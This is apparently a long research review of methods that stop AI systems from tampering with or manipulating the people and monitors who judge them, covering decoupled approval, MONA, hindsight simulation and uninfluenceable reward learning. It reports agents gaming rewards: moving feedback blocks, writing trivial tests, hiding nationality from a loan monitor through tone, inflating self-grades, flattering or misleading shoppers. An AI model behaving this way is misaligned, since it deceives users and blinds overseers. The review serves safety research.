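If a new goal or an interruption regularly diverts the agent's later actions, SARSA's estimates come to include the consequences. Q-learning calculates its estimates as if the agent would keep following its best plan. Drawing on two earlier analyses, Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA may naturally produce preserving agents, while methods such as Q-learning may naturally produce ignoring ones. This difference concerns only how each method treats later actions. In their usual form, both learn from the rewards the agent actually receives, so a developer would still have to ensure that outcomes are scored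 by the current reward function.

The ignoring agent is simpler to program when it plans with a model, because it doesn't need to calculate backward or predict future reward functions. But it optimizes for a hypothetical future in which its goal never changes, and Everitt and colleagues warn that this may restrict how developers can train it. Both variants need a reward function that the agent can apply to events that haven't happened. For the robot, that function is a line of code. People couldn't rate every future that an AI considers before each action, so an AI judged by people would need a learned model of their judgment, and any mistakes in that model could affect its choices.

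## How does decoupled approval separate the judged action from the one taken?

A person can rate one proposed action much more easily than they can rate every future an AI considers. Approval-based designs train an AI on these ratings of single actions, and decoupled approval adds a rule about which action each rating may reinforce.

### Rating actions instead of futures

In *Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a person, Hugh, who oversees an AI, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh therefore rarely has to rate anything himself, and Arthur can predict the ratings Hugh would give with more time and help than he really has.

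Unlike an ordinary reward, Hugh's rating already reflects where he expects an action to lead, so Arthur can choose each action by its immediate rating alone. Arthur then has no reason to accept a lower rating now to make Hugh easier to please later. But in chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how bad each action is. Christiano imagines that Arthur sees a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Hugh can prevent this by rating the crossing of an unsafe bridge very low and unnecessary caution only slightly low.

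The 2026 essay *act based approval directed agents for ida skeptics* uses a comparison from Abram Demski to explain why approval might remove the incentive to manipulate. An agent that maximizes the output of its reward function may edit the function, and scoring plans with the current function solves that problem. Similarly, an agent that maximizes a person's evaluation may manipulate the person. Having the current person score the plans solves this, because someone who has not been brainwashed will give a low score to a plan to brainwash them.

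This argument depends on when the person gives the rating. In one version of Christiano's design, Arthur learns from examples, and Hugh can rate any past action whenever he likes. Christiano writes that Arthur would not try to manipulate these ratings, but that its predictions depend on its own behavior, because what Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now. If Arthur persuades Hugh of something today and Hugh rates the persuasion tomorrow, Hugh will already have been persuaded when he gives the rating.

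### Two draws from one policy

The simplest fix is to get the rating first. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme called human-in-the-loop approval, in which the AI sends a supervisor a text description of a proposed action and waits for a score before acting. If the action then corrupts the supervisor, its score is already on record. However, the scheme protects each rating only from the action being rated, and earlier actions may already have changed the supervisor.

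Uesato and colleagues consider this scheme impractical, because the AI has to wait for a person at every step. Their alternative, decoupled approval, lets the AI act without waiting. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws an action $a$ from the current policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws a second action $k$, the query, from the same policy.
3. It asks the supervisor how good $k$ would have been in the situation where the AI chose $a$.
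4. It uses the answer to make $k$ more or less likely in future, and learns nothing about $a$.

The action the AI takes may still tamper with the supervisor's answer. But the inflated answer is credited to whichever action the supervisor was asked about, so tampering gets no special credit. The two actions are drawn separately and will sometimes be the same by chance.

Other designs separate judgment from action more completely. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) named the general idea decoupled reinforcement learning. In their version, the agent can receive feedback about a situation it isn't in. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke proposed a question-answering system that never trains on an answer a person has seen. Uesato and colleagues keep the feedback to the current situation because they expect the AI to learn faster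 from feedback about situations it meets.

### An assumption about the error

Everitt and colleagues prove that no training method can cope with every kind of corrupted feedback. For any true reward function $R$ with values from 0 to 1, and any way of distorting it, the opposite function $1-R$ produces the same observations under a suitably reversed distortion. An agent that sees only the observations can't tell which of the two reward functions is the true one, and whatever does well under one does badly under the other. So if every distortion is possible, any agent's worst-case shortfall from the best achievable reward is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

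In one example, a household robot receives maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower. The shower may have short-circuited its sensor, but the robot can't rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is faulty.

Decoupled approval therefore needs an assumption about how feedback can go wrong. Write $\delta(s,k)$ for the supervisor's true approval of query $k$ in state $s$, and $s'$ for the state after the AI has acted. Uesato and colleagues assume that the AI receives

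$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$$

The error $c_{s'}$ can be any size. It can depend on the AI's action, which helps determine $s'$, but not on the query. A button that adds 10 to every rating fits this assumption, but one that adds 10 only to ratings of button-pressing doesn't.

### Why the error cancels

The main algorithm is a small change to policy gradients, a standard method that adjusts a policy directly. Let $w$ stand for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, and $\pi_w(k \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy gives to $k$ in state $s$. After each rating, the algorithm makes the update

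$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid s)$$

The gradient $\nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid s)$ is the direction that makes $k$ more likely, and $\alpha$ scales the step. A higher rating moves the policy further in that direction. If $k = a$, this is ordinary training on approval.

To find the average update, substitute the formula for $\tilde d$ and split the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde d\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid s)\big]$$

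The last term is a product of two separate averages only because the error depends on $a$, the gradient depends on $k$, and the algorithm draws $a$ and $k$ independently. The second of those averages is always zero:

$$\sum_k \pi_w(k \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla_w \pi_w(k \mid s)}{\pi_w(k \mid s)} = \nabla_w \sum_k \pi_w(k \mid s) = \nabla_w 1 = 0$$

Probabilities must add up to 1, so an error that raises the feedback on every query equally can't make them all more likely. The error cancels out on average, and the algorithm makes the same average update it would have made with uncorrupted feedback. In ordinary training, the error and the gradient both depend on the same action, so they can't be averaged separately and the error remains in the update.

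This result concerns the average direction of each update. A single update can still be badly wrong, and large errors make training noisier. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a large neural network will end up with the best policy, since policy-gradient training can get stuck even when all the feedback is honest.

### Honest work against tampering

Suppose an AI chooses between honest work, which the supervisor rates 1, and tampering, rated 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives at that step. The AI currently chooses each action half the time, so the four combinations of action and query are equally likely. The last column shows a different kind of tampering, which raises only the ratings of tampering itself.

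| Action taken | Query | Feedback if tampering raises all ratings | Feedback if tampering raises only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Honest work | 1 | 1 |
| Honest work | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest work | 11 | 1 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | 10 |

Ordinary training uses queries only about the action taken, so only the first and last rows occur. Honest work gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so the AI learns to tamper. In decoupled training, all four rows occur. The third column averages 6 for queries about honest work and 5 for queries about tampering. Both averages are 5 too high, but honest work still scores 1 higher than tampering, which is the true difference.

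The same numbers give the strength of the push. If $p$ is the probability of tampering, the average update to its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is proportional to

$$p(1-p) \times (\text{average score of tampering} - \text{average score of honest work})$$

At $p = 0.5$, this comes to +2.25 in ordinary training and −0.25 in decoupled training. The decoupled push is weaker, but it equals the push that honest ratings of 0 and 1 would have produced.

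### When tampering raises only its own rating

The assumption does not hold in the last column of the table. Queries about honest work always score 1, while queries about tampering score 10 if the AI has just tampered and 0 otherwise, which averages to $10p$. Tampering therefore has the higher average score once $p$ exceeds 0.1, and at $p = 0.5$ it averages 5.

Above the threshold, the average update makes tampering more likely, which raises its score further. Tampering becomes rarer and its score falls if it starts below the threshold, so the starting policy can decide the outcome. The more an action improves its own rating, the rarer it has to be for decoupling to work, because the threshold is the true difference in approval divided by the size of the boost. A boost of 100 would lower the threshold to 1%.

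Uesato and colleagues call these "self-aggrandizing actions" and say their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method would still work with high probability if such actions were rare enough at every step, but they do not prove it.

The paper does not work out what this means for persuasion, so the application to people here is this report's own analysis. A chatbot that puts someone in a generous mood may raise all of that person's ratings by about the same amount, and decoupling would cancel the effect. Persuasion usually changes some ratings more than others. If an AI persuades someone to welcome conspiracy theories, that person will approve of being shown them but may feel no differently about weather reports.

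Bob, who rated exposure to conspiracy content −100 before his conversion and +100 after it, fits this pattern. Doing nothing is still worth 0 to him in either state. If the AI exposes him with probability $p$ just before he answers a query about exposure, the average answer is

$$-100(1-p) + 100p = 200p - 100$$

Decoupled training then favors exposure once $p$ exceeds 0.5. Asking the original Bob before each exposure would always give −100.

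The example favors the design by assuming that Bob recovers whenever the AI leaves him alone. Suppose one act of tampering instead permanently adds 10 to the supervisor's ratings of tampering. If the AI tampers with probability $p$ at each step, the supervisor has changed after $n$ steps with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Even if the AI tampers only 1% of the time and training leaves that rate unchanged, tampering outscores honest work on average from the eleventh step onward. When the effect is lasting, a low rate of tampering therefore gives little protection unless training eliminates the behavior quickly or a fresh judge takes over.

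### A hidden correlation in Q-learning

Uesato and colleagues also adapt Q-learning so that the query's estimated value moves toward the approval the AI observes. Drawing the query and the action independently is not enough, because the policy changes during training and affects both draws.

Pooling ratings from all of training can make tampering look better than honest work, even if honest work is rated higher in each half. Suppose the AI tampers 90% of the time in the first half and 10% in the second, and that tampering adds 10 to every rating, as in the original example. Queries about honest work average 10 in the first half and 2 in the second, while queries about tampering average 9 and 1. But most queries about tampering come from the first half, when ratings are inflated, and most queries about honest work come from the second. Over all of training, tampering averages 8.2 and honest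 work 2.8.

Dividing the size of each update by the probability of asking that query fixes this, because rare queries then count for more. In the example, both halves then count equally for each action, and the averages return to 6 and 5. Policy gradients don't need this correction because the gradient of $\log \pi$ already contains the division.

Uesato and colleagues prove that, with the correction and the original assumption about errors, the differences between the estimates converge to the true differences in approval, at least when the algorithm stores a separate estimate for every state and action. They also ran each version 100 times on a two-action problem with the same values of 1, 0 and 10. Corrected Q-learning favored the honest action for more than 80% of training in 98 runs. This happened in 15 runs without the correction and in no runs without decoupling.

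### Apples, blocks and a locked door

The larger experiments used *REALab*, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built for studying tampering. In most simulations, rewards reach the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. REALab stores feedback in a pair of blocks on the floor, whose positions relative to each other encode a number. An agent that pushes or carries a block changes its own feedback. Moving one block distorts a single reading, while moving the other also distorts every later reading.

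The blocks stand in for a person. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a digital assistant whose true reward they define as the user's satisfaction according to "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation". Moving a block represents either distorting what the user reports or changing what the user prefers.

In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 sits behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

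| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Standard learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

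The last row shows the benchmark, an agent whose rewards the blocks couldn't affect. It disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident, since it had nothing to gain from moving them. The decoupled policy-gradient agent also disturbed them in 6% of episodes. The agent trained with standard learning still tampered in 84% of episodes, even with an added penalty for detected tampering.

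Most of the reduction in tampering came from switching from standard learning to approval with a one-step horizon, which cut it from 78% to 18%. Decoupling cut it by a further 12 percentage points. Without decoupling, the approval-trained agents had no reason to seek out chances to tamper. They gathered apples as intended, but grabbed the blocks when their route passed close by. A chatbot is always in contact with the person who judges it, so I expect decoupling to matter more for chatbots than it did in this experiment.

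Each result is an average over only two training runs, with 5,000 test episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs for every method except standard learning, so the drop from 18% to 6% is probably real. Returns varied by up to 1 point, so the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 is too small to interpret.

A neural network, rather than a person, gave the approval in these experiments. It had already learned the task from secure rewards, so it was highly competent and could rate any number of actions. The network did not penalize tampering, which made the test harder in one respect, because the agents had to avoid tampering without any signal that it was bad. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the approving network had learned to avoid tampering. All the approval-trained agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes in that task, and decoupling had no visible benefit.

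The experiments also provide little evidence about persuasion. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that REALab doesn't satisfy their assumption exactly, so the method seems to work despite some violations. But Kumar and colleagues point out that the blocks can't permanently raise the feedback for one action while leaving the rest unchanged. Persuading a person would cause that kind of lasting, selective change in their feedback.

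### Language models that grade themselves

A test with language models supports a simpler form of separation, between a model's grade for its own answer and its reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer questions and then grade their own answers. In one condition the grade was the reward, while in another the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an external measure of quality.

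When Llama's self-grades were its reward, its reward for summarizing news articles rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of the summaries stayed at about 0.05. The self-grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92. When the reward ignored the self-grades, this gap shrank to about 0.55 for summaries and was close to zero or negative for arithmetic and movie reviews. The measure for summaries counts overlap with a reference text and can give decent summaries low scores, so some of the remaining gap may not be overconfidence.

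Ignoring the grades removed the reward for inflating them, but it didn't reward accurate grading. It also required a trustworthy external measure, whereas decoupled approval is meant for learning from a judge whom the AI can corrupt. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades anyway, for instance to influence whether its developer deploys it.

### Rating an action that nobody took

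Decoupling makes the supervisor's job harder. Someone who rates an action after the fact can look at what happened, but a supervisor who rates a query has to imagine what would have happened if the AI had done something else. Uesato and colleagues expect this to make good ratings harder to get. Their theory assumes that the supervisor knows the environment well enough to give accurate approval. If the supervisor doesn't, an action that looks good but has bad results will earn a high rating even without tampering.

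People also can't supply as many ratings as the experiments used, since most of the agents trained for about 100 million steps. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based systems that learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. For harder work, developers would probably have to train a model to stand in for the supervisor. According to *act based approval directed agents for ida skeptics*, the model's judgments may differ from those of the person it imitates, and it can't sensibly evaluate an idea that the person wouldn't understand, such as a step in inventing a technology that doesn't exist yet.

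A supervisor who is unsure where an action leads could wait to see its consequences, but those consequences can then influence the supervisor before they rate the action. Approval schemes differ in how much waiting they allow. *MONA*, which applies approval by foresight to language models, describes an extreme case in which the overseer could let the whole plan play out in the real world and base the approval on the final reward. This would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

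## Can judges approve an action before its effects reach them?

*MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), by a Google DeepMind team, describes a way to train AI on approval given before an action's consequences arrive. An overseer forecasts how useful each action will be, and training uses that forecast without checking it against what happens. MONA's overseer rates the action the AI took, unlike in decoupled approval, where the overseer rates an action drawn independently of the one taken.

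MONA combines the forecast with a one-step horizon. Such a short horizon would otherwise encourage clickbait, so MONA relies on the overseer to foresee this and rate clickbait lower.

### What each action gets credit for

Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action by its own reward plus the later rewards, which $\gamma$ scales down step by step:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

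MONA reinforces it by just two numbers:

$$M_t = r^I_t + r^A_t$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. $M_t$ does not depend on anything that happens at step $t+1$.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A chatbot advises a shopper over two turns. On the first, it can either answer plainly or try to win the shopper's trust. A plain answer earns 2 points, and the shopper rates the second turn 3. Winning trust earns only 1 point, but the shopper then gives 10 to whatever the chatbot recommends. The overseer notices nothing wrong with either first turn and forecasts that each will later benefit the shopper by 3 points. Later turns count in full ($\gamma = 1$).

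| First turn | Reward now | Reward on second turn | Ordinary score | Overseer's forecast | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Winning trust | 1 | 10 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

If the chatbot starts by choosing each option half the time, the average push on the log-odds of winning trust is $0.25 \times (11-5) = +1.5$ in ordinary training and $0.25 \times (4-5) = -0.25$ under MONA. MONA discourages the manipulation here without the overseer having to detect it, because the overseer has no reason to predict its payoff. If the overseer found the friendly first turn promising and forecast more than 4, MONA would favor winning trust instead.

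Both methods treat the second turn the same way, since nothing comes after it. If a shopper already trusts the chatbot for some other reason, MONA still rewards whatever that shopper rates highly.

*MONA* uses a causal influence diagram to prove that when the agent chooses an action, it has no incentive to control any later state or reward. It does have an incentive to control the approval of that action, for instance by making a human rater think the action will turn out well.

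The paper also proves that good forecasts can make up for the short horizon. If $r^A$ equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn, MONA finds that policy. If $r^A$ equals the future reward that a human expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Both theorems measure success by the reward as written, so they offer little assurance when that reward is flawed. A perfect forecast of the shopper's second rating would be 10, and MONA would then learn to win trust just as ordinary training does. The overseer has to forecast how much good the first turn will do, rather than how the shopper will rate the second.

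### Three tasks with a profitable cheat

The Google DeepMind team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, each with a way to cheat that took more than one step. In the main comparisons, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

In the first task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a small programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Of the three tasks, this one comes closest to letting a model shape its own judge, because the tests it writes determine how its program is graded. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model wrote trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with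 MONA earned less reward in training but did better on good tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had to tell the model to behave like a bad programmer, because it otherwise coded too well to leave room for improvement.

In the second task, the model summarized a synthetic loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always gave the right answer and cash flow gave it 70% of the time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that relied on cash flow could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. MONA scored roughly that. Ordinary training scored well above it because the summaries came to convey nationality through their tone, which the monitor rarely penalized. When the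 researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and MONA's did not.

The monitor may not have taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that training rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still kept its hints implicit. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

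The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes the final rates from data the MONA team had released for agents with neural-network policies. Agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures do not come from a new run of the original experiment.

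MONA could remove the cheat as well as keep an agent from discovering it. When the team started training from a policy that always obstructed the camera, MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch.

A fourth task was inconclusive. The team expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude across a series of auctions, but the bidders tried collusion, abandoned it, and ended up bidding much as they did under MONA.

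### How accurate the forecasts must be

The overseers in the two language-model tasks were crude. One ignored test coverage, and the other checked for a single forbidden topic. Training with MONA still produced useful behavior in both tasks.

In Camera Dropbox, the team added random noise to the overseer's forecasts and varied the horizon. With accurate forecasts, a one-step horizon was enough. As the noise grew, agents needed longer horizons to do the task reliably, and longer horizons made the cheat more likely. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating. With no forecasts, agents needed a longer horizon to finish the task, yet they cheated less than agents with very noisy forecasts. In a variant where obstructing the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, agents could use longer horizons without cheating, but developers of a real system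 wouldn't know how many steps its shortest cheat takes.

The forecasts in this grid came from a policy that the researchers had already optimized for the intended behavior. Real overseers don't have such a policy, so Heath replaced it with a learned overseer. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behavior, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating. The approval was the first probability minus the second. With the best version, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

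That zero is weak evidence because Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and an agent that mostly fails has few chances to cheat. Heath also ran most settings only once. The learned overseer was trained on examples of the cheat, whereas the appeal of MONA is that it should work when nobody knows what the cheat looks like.

### Influence within a single step

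MONA doesn't protect against a single action that gets undeserved approval. *MONA* gives sycophancy as an example, since a flattering reply is rewarded immediately. The natural step for a chatbot is one turn of dialogue, which can be enough to mislead someone. Williams and colleagues trained harmful chatbots on conversations with simulated users that lasted only one or two turns, so MONA would probably have prevented little of that harm if the approval had come from the users themselves.

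An overseer outside the conversation would be harder to flatter. But the overseer still has to see the AI's reply, and the method allows the AI to explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer rates it. The paper acknowledges that allowing this explanation makes one-step manipulation more likely. It generally advises keeping each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, and well short of what the AI would need to do unacceptable harm in a single step. For a highly persuasive system, that could mean very short steps.

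Longer schemes can also survive by accident. The first half of a two-part manipulation may look good to the overseer, and once it has happened, the second half earns reward immediately. According to the paper, this is much less dangerous than training that searches for such schemes. The shopper example supports this, because MONA discourages the first half in that case. A model might also pursue goals that the training never rewarded.

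### Good plans that nobody can foresee

Under MONA, an agent gets no credit for a hidden manipulation, and for the same reason it gets none for a brilliant plan the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of move 37 in the second game, which top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer judging by foresight would have rated the move poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. That is a real loss in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward is a person's opinion, a baffling move may score well because it is brilliant or because it changed the person, and the overseer can't tell which.

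Partly because of this drawback, the team did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025. It advised developers to improve their monitoring first and to reserve MONA for more capable systems, or for cases where even rare, well-disguised failures would be intolerable. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the method that April as a way to keep any long-term planning by AI understandable to humans. Shah and Farquhar (2026) review two years of safety work in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* and describe MONA as a strategy their team at the company has explored. They mention other safety work that has reached Google's production systems, such as probes that detect misuse from a model's internal activity, but no production use of MONA.

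Much current research makes agents better at long tasks by passing final rewards back to early actions, a connection that MONA removes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys methods for credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier steps deserve credit for a final result. The problem is severe in long tasks, where one wrong step near the start can cause dozens of correct later steps to receive the same penalty. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this by revaluing each step based on how the task ended.

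### The case for judging afterward

An AI can also distort people's forecasts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people who rate an answer immediately are rating the future they expect, and the answer has already shaped that expectation. Training on such ratings therefore favors answers that raise false hopes.

They write the two kinds of judgment as averages of the same quantity. Let $U(s)$ be the benefit the person can expect if the true state of the world is $s$. Then

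$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\,[U(s)]$$

where $b$ is what the person believes after the conversation and $w$ is what a separate model of the world predicts. The AI's reply can move $b$. It can't move $w$ as long as the developers keep the conversation out of that model's input. The model may be wrong about the world, but the AI gains nothing by talking the shopper into sharing its errors.

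In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. The world model then simulates how the purchase turns out, and the customer rates the service only after that. In training, a large language model simulated both the customer and the world.

In the main task, shoppers had a firm requirement, such as a TV with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see which products met it. Liang and colleagues scored the true result as −1 if the shopper bought a product that failed the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If the product was suitable, the score was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. A Llama-2-7B chatbot trained on immediate ratings had a satisfaction score of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true score of −0.71. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and the true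 score was +0.18. The true score was still +0.12 when the small chatbot's own model was the simulator, so the method works even with a fairly weak simulator.

They then tested two Llama-3-8B chatbots, one trained each way, on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

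| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The most important result is in the first row. People rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, so their immediate approval was almost no help in identifying which one had misled them. The other three differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

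The comparison favors hindsight in one respect, because the immediate ratings came from customers who couldn't see the product details. A MONA overseer with access to the catalog could have marked down a false claim about resolution without simulating anything. The study shows that hindsight beats uninformed foresight, but it would be harder for hindsight to beat an informed overseer.

Judgments made in hindsight can also miss failures. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended a suitable model at \$950 and didn't mention another at \$770. Customers in the simulation learned only how their own purchase had turned out, so nobody rated the chatbot lower for the omission.

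### When each judgment is open to influence

*MONA* shows what can go wrong when approval depends on outcomes. In its loan experiment, the team replaced a model that rated the summary with a frozen copy of the model that read the summary and made the loan decision. The summary was then approved according to the result. The frozen copy was not being trained and was not rewarded for cooperating. Even so, the summaries soon conveyed nationality through their tone again, and the frozen copy's decisions varied accordingly.

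The simulated customer in hindsight training is in a similar position to that frozen copy. A chatbot learns to say whatever leads the customer to outcomes that score well, which is desirable if the score is right. The score was right in the shopping task, where whether a TV has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, but deliberately wrong in the loan task. The disagreement is therefore about whether a developer has more reason to trust the measured outcome or the overseer's understanding of the action. The MONA team expects outcomes to become less trustworthy than overseers' understanding as systems grow more capable. It would keep judging actions by foresight and address one-step deception in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools.

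Neither side's experiments involve a change in what the person wants. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings get arbitrarily close to ratings based on the full outcome when the look ahead is long enough, but they assume the person's preferences stay fixed. Bob, once converted, would approve of a month of conspiracy posts in hindsight, just as he does under final reward.

| Who rates, and when | A false promise | A change in what the person wants | A setup that pays off steps later |
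|---|---|---|---|
| The user, right after the reply | Exposed | Exposed | Protected if later rewards don't count |
| A separate overseer, by forecast | Exposed if the overseer believes it | Protected unless the reply also sways the overseer | Protected unless the setup itself looks promising |
| The user, after simulated consequences | Protected where the simulation covers the point | Exposed | Exposed if the simulation runs that far |
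| The user, after real consequences | Protected once the truth comes out | Exposed | Exposed |

The third column is a reason to use a judge who never took part in the conversation. Such a judge could even look at simulated consequences without having heard the chatbot's promises. But an outsider may not want what the user wanted, which would make the outsider's approval a poor substitute for the user's.

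## Can the judge be the person as they would have been without the AI?

A record of the user's own earlier judgment avoids relying on an outsider but leaves out everything the user has learned since. Some designs therefore estimate what the user would say now if the AI had not influenced them.

### Learning a goal without choosing it

An AI that learns its reward function while it acts can affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a reward function. The banker's reward function is easy to satisfy and will earn the child a reward of 10, while the doctor's will earn 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child does best by asking the mother. The child is then picking the easier goal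 by picking whom to ask, rather than learning which goal to pursue.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behavior changes which reward function it can expect to end up with. An agent will even accept a penalty to rig the result. Suppose asking the mother carries a 1-point penalty under either reward function. The child still asks her, for a total of 9 instead of 1, although asking her is the worse choice under both the banker's function and the doctor's function.

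In an unriggable process, the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. The agent can still manipulate such a process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Either way, there is a one-half chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

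The stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. Write $\mu$ for a possible world and $h$ for everything the agent has done and observed. A process is uninfluenceable if its beliefs about the reward function $R$ always take the form

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The first factor depends only on the world, and the agent's actions can't change which world it started in. The second factor is ordinary learning about which world that is. The child's process meets this condition if the parents are sure to agree, because asking either parent then reveals the same fact.

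### The envelope that nobody wrote

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose people tell an agent to maximize whatever reward function someone will write and put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can forge the contents. If people instead tell it to maximize the reward function that person would have written had nobody turned the agent on, forgery is useless, because a forged reward function is no evidence of what the person would have written.

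To build such a counterfactual reward function, a designer picks a safe reference policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ and asks what the original learning process would have concluded if the agent had followed it:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_{\text{safe}}, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

The agent can then take any actions, but this hypothetical conclusion determines the scores. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, for example, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent able to predict the user's correction could gather diamonds instead.

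Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step away and the mother two. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The reference policy was to go to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent did | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
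| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Walked to the mother and back for an answer it could predict | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | Asked nobody and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asked the father, who was closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, not known in advance | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The third row favors the counterfactual agent, since the researchers defined the right answer by the policy that agent used. The second row doesn't have this weakness, because both parents would have said "doctor". The standard agent avoided asking because it gave each career a probability of one half until it asked, which made taking the money look worth 4.9.

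### Reasons to gather information

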